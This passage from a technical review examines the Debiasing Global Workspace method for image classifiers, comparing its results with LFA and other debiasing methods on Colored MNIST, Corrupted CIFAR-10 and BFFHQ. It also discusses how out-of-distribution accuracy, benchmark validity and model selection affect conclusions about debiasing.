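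The distinction makes it possible to predict where division by region can help. A chest drain, a metal token on an X-ray and the water behind a bird each occupy their own region of the image, but a scanner's noise pattern and the bias attributes in the three standard debiasing datasets do not. In Colored MNIST the colour is in the strokes of the digit, in Corrupted CIFAR-10 the corruption covers the whole image, including the object, and in BFFHQ age and gender are visible in the same face. The gains on Waterbirds and UrbanCars are therefore weak evidence that slots would help on these three datasets.

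Slots can, however, divide any set of vectors, not only patches. The Debiasing Global Workspace applies them to vectors computed from the combined intrinsic and bias codes. These vectors do not correspond to places in the image, which avoids the problem of shared pixels but also removes the main reason to expect a useful division. Neighbouring patches of one object tend to have similar features, which slot attention can group, but nothing comparable guarantees that vectors computed from a mixed code will group by attribute.

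## The Debiasing Global Workspace, step by step

The Debiasing Global Workspace (DGW) combines separate intrinsic and bias codes with slots. It starts from LFA, Lee and colleagues' method with two encoders and swapped codes, and passes the joined code through slots before classification. Hong and colleagues posted it as a preprint in March 2024. That December, Hong, Jeon and colleagues (2024) presented a revised version at a workshop as *A Cognitive Framework for Learning Debiased and Interpretable Representations*, which appears in the proceedings as *Debiasing Global Workspace*. The computation is nearly the same in both versions, but they justified slots in the preprint on the grounds that slots favour shape over texture, and in the workshop paper by analogy with Global Workspace Theory.

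### One image through the network

Take a green 7 from Colored MNIST, where almost all 7s are blue. In training, it goes through six steps:

1. The intrinsic encoder $\phi^i$ and the bias encoder $\phi^b$ each turn the image into a code. The network joins the two codes into one vector, $e=[\phi^i(x);\phi^b(x)]$.
2. A linear layer turns $e$ into $L$ short vectors of $d$ numbers each. These play the part that image patches play in ordinary slot attention.
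3. $C$ slots, also of $d$ numbers each, divide the short vectors among themselves through one to three rounds of slot attention.
4. Each short vector sends a query to the finished slots and gets back a weighted average of their contents. A decoder combines these answers into a new code $\tilde e$, which is as long as $e$.
5. The network mixes the old code with the new one, $\bar e=\alpha e+(1-\alpha)\tilde e$, where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
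6. A linear classifier predicts the digit from $\bar e$.

Steps 2 to 6 run in two parallel branches, one intrinsic and one for the bias. Each branch has its own slots and its own classifier, $\psi^i$ or $\psi^b$, but both start from the whole joined code. As in LFA, blocked gradients keep the two branches' training separate, and here that includes the training of their slots.

Each branch has 2 slots of 8 numbers (16 in total) for Colored MNIST, 5 of 16 (80) for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 10 of 32 (320) for BFFHQ. In Lee and colleagues' system, the joined code has 32 numbers for a digit and 1,024 for a face. If Hong and colleagues kept those sizes, the slots hold half as many numbers as the digit code and just under a third as many as the face code. As with other slot methods, the number and size of the slots don't limit the information in bits.

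The old code can also bypass the slots, because step 5 mixes it back in. Hong and colleagues draw $\alpha$ from a Beta distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. With their setting for the digits, $\alpha$ is above 0.9 in about a third of draws, so the classifier receives almost exactly the old code. In another third, it receives almost only what came back from the slots.

At test time, only the intrinsic classifier makes a prediction, which both papers write as $\psi^i(e)$, using the original code $e$ rather than the mixed code $\bar e$. If the formula is exact, the slots take no part in classifying test images. They would affect the result only by changing how the encoders and the classifier train, so they would not be a bottleneck in the usual sense. Either way, the final classifier receives the bias code as well as the intrinsic one. For the green 7, it has access to whatever the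 bias encoder recorded about green, and only training discourages it from using that information.

### The full loss

Written with one symbol for each weight, the training loss in the preprint is

$$
\begin{aligned}
L={}&W(\bar e)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\psi^i(\bar e),y\big)+\lambda_{\text{re}}\,\mathrm{GCE}\big(\psi^b(\bar e),y\big)\\
&+\lambda_{\text{swap}}\Big[W(\bar e)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\psi^i(\bar e_{\text{swap}}),y\big)+\lambda_{b}\,\mathrm{GCE}\big(\psi^b(\bar e_{\text{swap}}),\tilde y\big)\Big]\\
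&+\lambda_{\text{ent}}\big[H(A_i)+H(A_b)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the reweighting from *Learning from Failure* (LfF), with the bias branch as the helper network and $W$ as the relative difficulty of the image.

The second line is LFA's delayed swapping, where $\tilde y$ is again the label of the image that supplied the bias code. The swapped code goes through the slots in the same way as an unswapped code.

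Only the third line is new compared with LFA. $A_i$ and $A_b$ are the tables of attention weights from step 4, and

$$H(A)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_k -a_k\log a_k,$$

where the sum runs over all $|A|$ weights in the table. Lowering this entropy encourages each short vector to rely on few slots. The term is small. With natural logarithms, $-a\log a$ never exceeds 0.37, and Hong and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{ent}}$ to 0.01, so the whole line adds at most 0.0074. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten digits has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The entropy term could still matter late in training, when the other losses are low.

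The workshop version applies the entropy term to the attention weights from step 3, for both the original and the swapped code. Its slots start from learned values, whereas the preprint's pseudocode draws their starting values from a learned Gaussian. The preprint's appendix, however, names a slot method that uses learned starting values. Hong and colleagues also tried a residual connection, which adds the slots' output to the old code instead of mixing the two at random.

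The preprint's appendix shows that the settings varied more than the main text suggests. On Colored MNIST, the team used 3 slots when 0.5% of the images were conflicting, 2 slots at 1%, 5 slots at 2% and 2 slots at 5%. The number of attention rounds and some of the loss weights also changed with the share of conflicting images. The team searched for the best number of rounds on each task, but they don't mention a validation set.

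### Accuracy

The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over three runs, with the reported spread. Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 have unbiased test sets, while the BFFHQ test set has only conflicting faces. "Slots only" is an ordinary network with the module from Concept-Centric Transformers attached and no debiasing losses. ReBias is designed for texture-like biases.

| Method | Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Colored MNIST, 1% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | BFFHQ, 0.5% |
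|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 36.2 ± 1.8 | 50.8 ± 2.3 | 22.8 ± 0.3 | 42.0 ± 0.3 | 54.5 ± 0.6 |
| Slots only | 26.3 ± 1.1 | 40.1 ± 2.1 | 15.2 ± 0.3 | 35.6 ± 0.8 | 52.6 ± 1.1 |
| LfF | 47.5 ± 3.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 48.8 ± 0.9 | 63.6 ± 2.9 |
| LFA | 67.4 ± 1.7 | 79.0 ± 1.0 | 27.9 ± 1.0 | 50.3 ± 1.1 | 59.5 ± 3.8 |
| DGW, preprint | 68.9 ± 2.8 | 81.3 ± 1.2 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 51.3 ± 0.7 | 63.7 ± 0.6 |
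| DGW, workshop, mixing | 68.9 ± 2.8 | 81.3 ± 1.2 | 29.6 ± 0.5 | 52.3 ± 0.8 | 66.9 ± 1.0 |
| DGW, workshop, residual | 70.3 ± 1.2 | 77.4 ± 0.4 | 30.4 ± 2.2 | 50.3 ± 1.9 | 65.6 ± 3.3 |
| ReBias (bias type given) | 72.2 ± 1.5 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 20.8 ± 0.2 | 41.1 ± 0.2 | 58.0 ± 0.2 |

DGW and LFA both do far better than the ordinary network. They share the same encoders, reweighting and swapping, so the slots contribute only the difference between them, which is mostly small. In the hardest Colored MNIST setting, the mixing version of DGW beats LFA by 1.5 points, less than its spread of 2.8. With 2% conflicting images, it scores 84.6% against LFA's 85.0%, and with 5% the two are almost equal. The residual version is 1.6 points behind LFA on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images and ties with it on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5%.

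Hong and colleagues write that both versions outperform LFA on all datasets. This is true when results are averaged over each dataset's settings, but not in every setting.

The spreads are standard deviations according to both main texts, although the preprint's appendix mentions 95% confidence intervals. If they are standard deviations, none of the 18 comparisons between LFA and the two workshop versions is significant at the usual 5% level in a Welch t-test, which allows for unequal spreads. Three runs are too few to detect differences of this size. But the mixing version beats LFA in eight of nine settings, which would happen only about 2% of the time if each comparison were a coin toss. There may be a small real gain, but something other than the slots could explain it. For example, on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, Hong and colleagues also raised the weight on the bias branch's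 losses to 15, from the 10 that Lee and colleagues used.

BFFHQ has the largest gain, 7.4 points for the mixing version, but some of it comes from the low score of 59.5% that Hong and colleagues measured in their own run of LFA. Lee and colleagues had published 63.87%, with a spread of only 0.31, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) got 63.07% when they ran LFA on the same dataset for *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*. The preprint's 63.7% is no clear improvement on either of those figures, while the workshop paper's 66.9% is three or four points higher. If Lee and colleagues' published scores are used for all nine settings, the preprint version leads in only two, the workshop's mixing version in three and the residual version in five.

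Rerunning a baseline is normally fairer than copying its published score, because both methods then use the same code and hardware. But the three teams' results for LFA on the hardest Colored MNIST setting were 65.2%, 67.4% and 68.8%, a range wider than DGW's gain in that setting.

The BFFHQ score also rose by 3.2 points between the preprint and the workshop paper, and three of the four Corrupted CIFAR-10 scores rose slightly, while the baseline scores stayed the same. The new entropy term may have caused the increases, but Hong and colleagues don't explain them.

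One sentence in the workshop paper describes the test images as "clean data containing no bias-conflicting samples", which must be a mistake. If it were true, a classifier that used only colour would score close to 100% on Colored MNIST, but the ordinary network scored 36.2%. The caption of the results table also describes the BFFHQ test set as bias-conflicting.

### Slots without the debiasing losses

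The row for slots alone is the most informative. Adding the attention module to an ordinary network lowered accuracy in all nine settings, by 1.9 to 10.7 points. In the hardest Colored MNIST setting, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 26.3%. One test image in ten has the expected colour, so if both networks classified all of those correctly, accuracy on the other images was about 29% without the module and 18% with it.

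Together with LFA, this gives a rough two-by-two comparison for that setting:

| | Without slots | With slots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.2% | 26.3% |
| Two encoders with reweighting and swapping | 67.4% | 68.9% or 70.3% |

Reweighting and swapping, together with the second encoder, add about 31 points. Slots then add another 1.5 to 2.9 points, but without the debiasing losses they reduce the score by about 10. These results are hard to reconcile with the preprint's argument that slots are a natural defence against bias because they attend to shape. The results fit the conjecture that averaging features into slots preserves colour better than shape, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

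The comparison is imperfect because the module from Concept-Centric Transformers differs from the one in DGW, and its preference for shape appeared in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, not in a small network trained on coloured digits. The module may also have trained badly. If so, accuracy should be lower on aligned images too, but the results table doesn't report those separately. Hong and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that the configuration matters and that theirs works. That is reasonable, but it means the slots need the debiasing losses, and in LFA those losses work almost as well without slots.

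Several experiments could isolate what the slots contribute:

- Replace the slot module with ordinary layers that have the same number of parameters, and keep everything else. If accuracy stays the same, the gain comes from extra capacity.
- Replace the slots' answer in step 5 with random noise of a similar size. Mixing codes at random can act as regularisation whatever the second code contains.
- Vary the number and size of the slots with all other settings fixed. If limited capacity helps, accuracy should fall when there are too many slots, as it did in the bouncing-ball experiments.
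- Remove the entropy term, or put slots in only one of the branches.
- Test the same trained network with the slots in use and with the slots bypassed.

The preprint's appendices contain none of these. The workshop paper adds the slots-only baseline and the comparison between mixing and a residual connection. That comparison is a partial ablation, and the similar scores for the two versions suggest that random mixing isn't essential. The slot counts in the preprint's appendix (3, 2, 5 and 2 as conflicting images become more common) show no pattern pointing to an ideal capacity.

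### Attention masks

Hong and colleagues also argue that the two branches learn different attributes, which would be valuable even without higher accuracy. Their main evidence is the attention weights from step 4, shown as masks over the input images.

On Colored MNIST, the intrinsic branch's masks follow the shapes of the digits, while the bias branch's masks are almost identical for digits of the same colour. In one figure, the bias masks for a purple 2, 3, 0 and 6 are nearly the same, and the mask for a pink 7 is similar. This is decent evidence that the bias branch responds to colour, since those digits have little else in common.

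The evidence about the intrinsic branch is weaker. A digit's colour is in its strokes, so a mask that follows the strokes covers the colour too. A better test would be to recolour the same image of a 7 several times and check whether the intrinsic mask and code stay the same.

It is also unclear how the masks relate to regions of an image. The attention weights belong to the $L$ short vectors from step 2, which come from the joined code and not from patches of the image. For the digits, the encoder is a fully connected network, whose output has no spatial layout. Hong and colleagues explain how they set a threshold to show only the strongest weights, but not how they assigned a weight to a region of the image. The networks used for the mask visualizations also differ from some of those in the results table. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the team used 10 slots for the visualizations and 5 or 6 for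 the accuracy figures.

The two papers describe the masks for Corrupted CIFAR-10 differently. In both, the intrinsic masks pick out uncorrupted parts of the image. In the preprint, the bias masks cover both corrupted and uncorrupted parts, but the preprint also describes the two sets of masks as almost perfectly inverse. These descriptions conflict, because a mask that covers everything can't be the inverse of one that covers a part. In the workshop paper, the bias masks cover the corrupted areas and do not overlap with the intrinsic masks.

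Both accounts assume that part of the image is uncorrupted, but Wang and colleagues describe the corruption in this dataset as affecting the entire image. Brightness, contrast, blur, saturation and pixelation do change the whole picture, and Lee and colleagues applied every type of corruption at its most severe level. The workshop paper's examples are a truck, a car, a dog and a horse. If the published lists of objects and corruptions match in order, most trucks are pixelated, most cars have altered contrast and most dogs are blurred, so these images have no clean region. Frost and impulse noise are less even and may leave some areas less damaged. "Uncorrupted" can therefore mean, at most, that the damage is harder to see in that part of the image.

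The BFFHQ masks are even harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues describe the bias branch's masks as chaotic. In the intrinsic branch, one slot highlights the cheeks and another the areas around them. They explain this by the need to recognise gender, but the label in BFFHQ is age, and gender is the bias attribute. If the intrinsic branch relied on gender, it would have learned the shortcut. The explanation is more likely a slip, but it shows how easy it is to find a plausible explanation for a mask. In their earlier paper on Concept-Centric Transformers, Hong and colleagues acknowledged an unsettled debate over how far attention weights can be interpreted.

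### Clustering, layer similarity and calibration

Three further measurements don't depend on masks. First, the team grouped the encoders' outputs on Colored MNIST into clusters and computed the V-score, which is high when each cluster contains one class and each class falls into one cluster. DGW's intrinsic encoder scored higher than the ordinary network and LFA, and its bias encoder scored higher than LFA's. One would expect a more accurate classifier to produce tighter clusters by digit. These clusters don't show that the intrinsic code has lost the colour, because a cluster of 7s can still have blue members on one side and green ones on the other. Training a small classifier to read the colour from the intrinsic code would directly test whether that information remains.

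The second measurement, centred kernel alignment, compares how two networks' layers represent the same images. Many layers of LFA resembled those of the ordinary network, while DGW's layers resembled them much less. This shows that DGW computes something different, but not that it is less biased. A comparison between DGW's own two encoders would provide more evidence about separation.

The third is calibration. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, and negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Lower is better for both. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, DGW does slightly better than LFA on both measures in most settings. With 0.5% conflicting images, DGW's calibration error is 11.85% and LFA's is 12.09%. At 1%, contrary to the workshop paper's claim that DGW is consistently the best, LFA's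 error is lower, at 11.45% compared with 11.53% for DGW.

The results for Colored MNIST appear only in the preprint's appendix, and they conflict with each other.

| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.9% | 13.17 |
| LFA | 4.35% | 67.72 |
| DGW | 3.41% | 271.71 |

DGW is the best of the three by the first measure but by far the worst by the second. A classifier that gave every digit a probability of 10% would have an NLL of 2.3. An average of 271.71 would mean that DGW gives the correct digit a probability extremely close to zero in many of its errors, which is hard to reconcile with a calibration error of 3.41% and an accuracy of 68.9%. The reported NLL may be a sum over several images. Hong and colleagues attribute the high value to DGW being less affected by the bias, but a less biased classifier should have a lower NLL on unbiased data.

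Swapping the bias codes at test time, as Lee and colleagues did with LFA, would be the most direct test of separation. DGW's classifier also receives both codes, but Hong and colleagues don't report this test.

### Limitations that the authors name

In both papers, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the extra modules make the network larger and slower to train. They call these increases minimal in the workshop paper but give no training times for DGW. In the same paper, they criticise other methods for needing auxiliary models, although DGW trains a second encoder, a second classifier and two sets of slots, and predicts with only one of the classifiers.

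They also concede that the design departs from Global Workspace Theory, in which all modules share one workspace. DGW has two, one for each branch. They tried a single workspace and found its accuracy unstable on biased data. They suggest fixing this by manually assigning some slots to intrinsic attributes and others to bias attributes. The result is revealing because competition between slots was supposed to divide the attributes without supervision. In the final design, the separate branches and their losses divide the attributes before the slots are involved.

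### Other methods on the same datasets

Hong and colleagues compare DGW with three methods that receive some information about the bias. HEX and ReBias assume that the bias is in texture, and EnD uses a bias label for every training image. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, HEX (30.3%) and EnD (34.3%) still scored below the ordinary network. ReBias trains against a network that sees only small patches and so learns mainly colour and texture. It scored 72.2% in the same setting and 97.1% with 5% conflicting images, where DGW scored about 89%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, however, ReBias did slightly worse than the ordinary network. DGW improves on ordinary training for all three datasets without such assumptions, which is an advantage over ReBias, but LFA does too.

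They left out SelecMix, which creates new training images by mixing existing ones, partly because it is a data-augmentation method and partly because it took about four times as long to train. The first reason isn't very strong, since LFA and DGW also augment data, by swapping codes. Wang and colleagues did include SelecMix, and the table shows their results in per cent. LfF+BE is a later improvement of *Learning from Failure*, and ETF-Debias is their own method.

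| Method, as run by Wang and colleagues | Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | BFFHQ, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 57.78 | 31.00 | 53.04 | 65.60 |
| LfF+BE | – | 23.68 | 57.93 | 67.07 |
| LFA | 68.83 | 30.12 | 49.99 | 63.07 |
| SelecMix | 70.53 | 33.30 | 54.69 | 65.00 |
| ETF-Debias (uses bias labels) | 71.63 | 40.06 | 65.34 | 73.60 |

ETF-Debias gives the classifier a fixed vector for each image's bias attribute, such as its colour, alongside the features the network learns. Since the classifier already has the colour, training rewards the network less for extracting it and more for learning the shape. At test time, Wang and colleagues replace the fixed vector with zeros. They also tested random vectors of the same length in place of their evenly spaced ones, a kind of ablation that DGW lacks. Accuracy fell severely, so the choice of vectors matters.

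DGW's best scores for these four settings are 70.3%, 30.4%, 52.3% and 66.9%. It scores close to SelecMix on Colored MNIST and to LfF+BE on BFFHQ, and neither of those methods needs bias labels. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it trails several methods. ETF-Debias leads it by about 10 points on the harder setting and 13 on the easier one, but ETF-Debias needs labels that DGW doesn't, so the gap reflects the value of those labels more than a flaw in DGW.

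Small differences between the two teams' tables mean little, since *Learning from Failure* scored 57.78% on the hardest Colored MNIST setting in Wang and colleagues' runs and 47.5% in Hong and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues also describe their unbiased test sets as half aligned and half conflicting, but their Colored MNIST test set is probably the usual one, with about a tenth of the images aligned. An ordinary network gets nearly all aligned digits right, so it would score at least about 50% on a half-aligned set, and theirs scored 32.22%.

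Scores on Corrupted CIFAR-10 even depend on which corruptions are used. With 0.5% conflicting images, LFA scored 29.95% on the standard version and 36.89% on a version with a different set of ten corruptions. Datasets with similar names can also differ in difficulty. *Bias In, Bias Out?* reports 92.0% on BiasedMNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, but an ordinary network already scores 75.1% there, about twice its score on Colored MNIST.

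*BiasEdit* compares methods in a harder setting, where the training data has no conflicting images. On conflicting test digits, LFA scored 0.81%, *Learning from Failure* 1.13%, and the paper's own image-editing method 91.28%. On conflicting faces, they scored 35.12%, 39.52% and 62.46%. The paper doesn't test DGW, but DGW takes its weights from *Learning from Failure* and its swapping from LFA, so it would probably fail in the same way.

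## What out-of-distribution accuracy can and cannot show

DGW's best BFFHQ score, 66.9%, is its accuracy on bias-conflicting faces only. The same network would almost certainly score higher on a test set that also contained the bias-aligned faces, young women and old men. Researchers use at least three accuracy measures of this kind, which can rank the same methods differently, and none of them shows how a network reached its answers.

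### Three scores for one classifier

A *group* $g$ is a combination of a label and a bias attribute. BFFHQ has four groups: young women and old men, who are bias-aligned, and young men and old women, who are bias-conflicting. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any group,

$$\min_{g}\,P\big(\hat y=y\mid g\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the classifier's answer and $y$ the correct one. Ye and colleagues give the matching definition for the loss, where the worst group is the one with the highest average loss. Accuracy on a balanced test set averages over all the groups, and bias-conflicting accuracy averages over the conflicting ones. The lowest of several numbers can't exceed their average, so worst-group accuracy is never higher than either of these.

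Suppose a classifier judges age correctly for 99% of aligned faces and 54.5% of conflicting ones. Hong and colleagues measured the lower figure for an ordinary network. On a test set split evenly between the two kinds of faces, the classifier would score about 77%. The table compares this classifier with three that ignore age.

| Classifier | Aligned faces | Conflicting faces | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
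| The example | 99% | 54.5% | 77% |
| Reads only gender | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads only gender, in reverse | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The conflicting set can distinguish a classifier that reads gender from one that guesses, which the balanced set can't. But gender still predicts age perfectly among the conflicting faces, only in reverse, so a classifier that calls every man young and every woman old scores 100% there. A method that gives conflicting images too much weight could push a network in that direction, and only testing on the aligned faces would reveal it.

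Worst-group accuracy is 0% for both gender-based classifiers. It can also show a difference in accuracy between the two conflicting groups. If the 54.5% were the average of 70% on young men and 39% on old women, the worst-group accuracy would be 39%.

*Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares nine methods, counting ordinary training. The team includes researchers behind LFA. On BFFHQ, ReBias scored 76.64% on the balanced set and 54.52% on conflicting faces, almost the same as in the example. The next table shows the paper's results with 1% conflicting images in training. The accuracy on aligned images can be calculated from the other two figures.

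| Method | Balanced set | Conflicting faces | Aligned faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.05% | 57.26% | 98.84% |
| LfF | 73.37% | 60.72% | 86.02% |
| LFA | 76.10% | 58.02% | 94.18% |

Both debiasing methods are more accurate than ERM on conflicting faces but less accurate on the balanced set. LfF gains 3.5 points on the conflicting half of the faces and loses almost 13 on the other half. Reporting only conflicting or only balanced accuracy hides this tradeoff. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports both for BFFHQ, and *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) uses worst-group accuracy as well.

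Average accuracy on data like the training set can hide even more. Li and colleagues list ERM at 95.60% average accuracy on CelebA's hair-colour task and 47.20% on its worst group. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on different selections of 10% of Waterbirds and found that classifiers with similar average accuracies could have very different worst-group accuracies.

Worst-group accuracy is noisy, though, because the worst group is often small. CelebA's usual test set has only 180 blond men. If the 47.20% comes from those photographs, its standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points over another method may be due to chance.

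### From a score to a conclusion

Someone who takes a high score on such a test as proof of successful debiasing is assuming four things:

1. The test breaks the correlation that the network learned.
2. A network can't score highly on the test while using the bias attribute.
3. A method that succeeds on this test will also succeed on others.
4. The method raised the score by separating the intrinsic attribute from the bias attribute.

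### Which correlation the test breaks

In Colored MNIST, researchers assign the colours themselves, so they can make colour independent of the digit. With photographs, they can only balance attributes that someone has labelled. Suppose that older people in BFFHQ wore glasses more often than younger people, among both men and women. Glasses would still predict age just as well after gender was balanced. A classifier that relied on glasses could do well in all four combinations of age and gender, then fail on photographs in which many young people wear them.

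A test may also break a correlation that networks hardly use. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) measured how much an ordinary network's accuracy varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.65 percentage points on ImageNetBG, a benchmark with varied backgrounds, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. A good score on ImageNetBG is therefore poor evidence of debiasing, because an ordinary network is already about equally accurate on every group.

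### A perfect score while using colour

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the second assumption can fail. Their Theorem 3 concerns the linear classification model described earlier. It assumes support overlap and a gap between the classes for the invariant features, and both kinds of feature must be bounded in training. A classifier *relies on* spurious features if it gives them any weight other than zero. The theorem has two parts:

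- If every *combination* of invariant and spurious values in a new environment also occurs in training, ERM and IRM both reach the lowest possible error everywhere. Some of the classifiers that do so rely on the spurious features.
- If the spurious features can take new values, ERM and IRM fail, and no classifier that relies on those features reaches the lowest error everywhere.

Their earlier two-feature example, in which the label equals the shape, shows how this is possible. Any classifier that gives shape more weight than colour, with the threshold at half the total weight, is right for all four combinations. For example, if shape has a weight of 1 and colour 0.9, the classifier predicts 1 when the sum reaches 0.95.

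| Shape | Colour | Sum | Prediction | Distance from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.95 |

This classifier scores 100% on the unbiased set, the conflicting set and the worst group, although colour has nearly as much weight as shape. Its reliance on colour shows only in how close the conflicting samples are to the threshold. If a faint digit had a shape value of 0.94 instead of 1, the classifier would get it wrong when the colour conflicted with the shape, but not when they agreed.

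Whether the weight on colour matters depends on the classifier's intended use. It does no harm if new data contains only familiar combinations of colour and shape, with no extra noise. A high score supports that narrower conclusion and rules out a classifier that follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree.

The standard benchmarks come fairly close to covering every combination. Even the hardest Colored MNIST setting has 249 conflicting images for 90 unexpected pairs of digit and colour, or nearly three per pair. ERM still scores only 36.2% there. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about linear classifiers that minimise the error over the whole training distribution, while a large network can memorise a few hundred exceptions.

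Low out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't prove that a network relies on the bias attribute, because the network may be bad at recognizing shapes. The gap between accuracy on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images is more informative. For ERM on Colored MNIST, Lee and colleagues found a gap of 72.94 points when 0.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting and 7.28 points when 20% were. But a method can also narrow the gap by losing accuracy on aligned images, as LfF did on BFFHQ.

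### Whether success carries over to other tests

Bell and colleagues compared 22 methods on eight main benchmarks and found that the benchmarks often disagree. They began with 2023 results from SubpopBench, a library of such tests. In those results, DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, where networks recognise objects in varied contexts. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, LISA came first on Waterbirds instead of DFR, so the top method on a benchmark can change when another team repeats the comparison.

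They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training does clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark agrees with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

The last criterion requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train the same architecture twice, once by ERM and once with each sample weighted inversely to the size of its group, which makes the shortcut less useful. They then compare how well the two networks, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ and $M_{\text{RW}}$, predict the labels $Y$ of the worst test group from its inputs $X$:

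$$K=\log\frac{P\big(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}\mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{RW}}\big)}{P\big(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}\mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{ERM}}\big)}.$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. If $K$ is near zero or negative, the difficulty comes from something else. Mutual information between the label and the bias attribute would be simpler to compute, but it doesn't measure whether a network can extract the attribute. A network given only greyscale images can't use colour, however well colour predicts the label. As a check, Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds, which raised $K$, and then made the backgrounds noisy or plain grey, which lowered it.

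For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated how strongly the methods' scores correlate. If a benchmark is valid, this correlation should weaken as the difference in $K$ grows. The last column of the table shows how steeply it weakens, and the two middle columns show standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy across methods | Convergent validity |
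|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG fails all three criteria. MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, fails the last, though its creators did not design it as a test of debiasing. Waterbirds and CelebA do well, although Bell and colleagues think researchers should stop using CelebA because its binary gender labels could be harmful. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so its disagreement with Waterbirds is less surprising. However, the criteria have no fixed pass marks. MetaShift passes on discriminative power with 2.95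 and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16, which is not a large difference.

CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and Group DRO had high worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks. They mostly work by rebalancing groups or classes, and none splits the representation into intrinsic and bias parts.

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of one's own data. This beat choosing by the average over valid benchmarks in five of eight trials and tied in one. The mean gain over the usual practice of averaging all benchmarks was only about 0.35 points across the eight trials, so the evidence for this approach is weak. Calculating $K$ also requires group labels, which people don't have when the bias in their data is unknown.

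A debiasing method that works under a strong bias may not work under a milder version of the same bias. Lee and colleagues included training sets with 20% conflicting images, which most earlier studies left out. ERM then scored 95.47% on the balanced BFFHQ set, against 83.59% for LfF and 91.04% for LFA. It also beat both methods on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. Hong and colleagues tested DGW only up to 5% conflicting images, so their results don't show whether it would reduce accuracy at 20%. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* goes further by including unbiased training data in its tests.

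Rankings also change between text tasks. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa. On HANS, which tests whether models mistake shared words for evidence that one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa scored 74.5% without debiasing and BERT about 52.4%. On CivilComments, which tests toxicity detection in comments that mention different identities, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7% and BERT's was 59.0%. The debiasing method that helped BERT most on HANS was more than 7 points behind the best method on CivilComments.

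### How model selection leaks the answer

Every method has settings to choose, such as loss weights and when to stop training. If a team trains fifty networks and reports the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, it has used labels for the bias attribute, even though those labels never enter the loss. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) therefore distinguishes methods that use bias labels in training, methods that use them only for model selection and tuning, and methods that don't use them at all.

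Without those labels, a validation set drawn from the training data favours the shortcut. With 0.5% conflicting images, the classifier from the BFFHQ example scores 98.8% on such a set, while the one that uses only gender scores 99.5%, so choosing by average accuracy would select the wrong one. *RC2020 Report* (2021), a reproduction of ReBias on coloured digits, found the same problem in practice. An ordinary network, a deliberately biased one and ReBias all scored 100% on biased validation data. On unbiased data, when colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, they scored 73.04%, 10% and 75.79% respectively.

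Lee and colleagues found that the original papers on ReBias, LfF and LFA did not specify how they chose their settings. They propose the *Align-Conflict score*, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on aligned samples ($A$) and conflicting samples ($C$) in the validation set:

$$\text{AC}=\frac{2AC}{A+C}.$$

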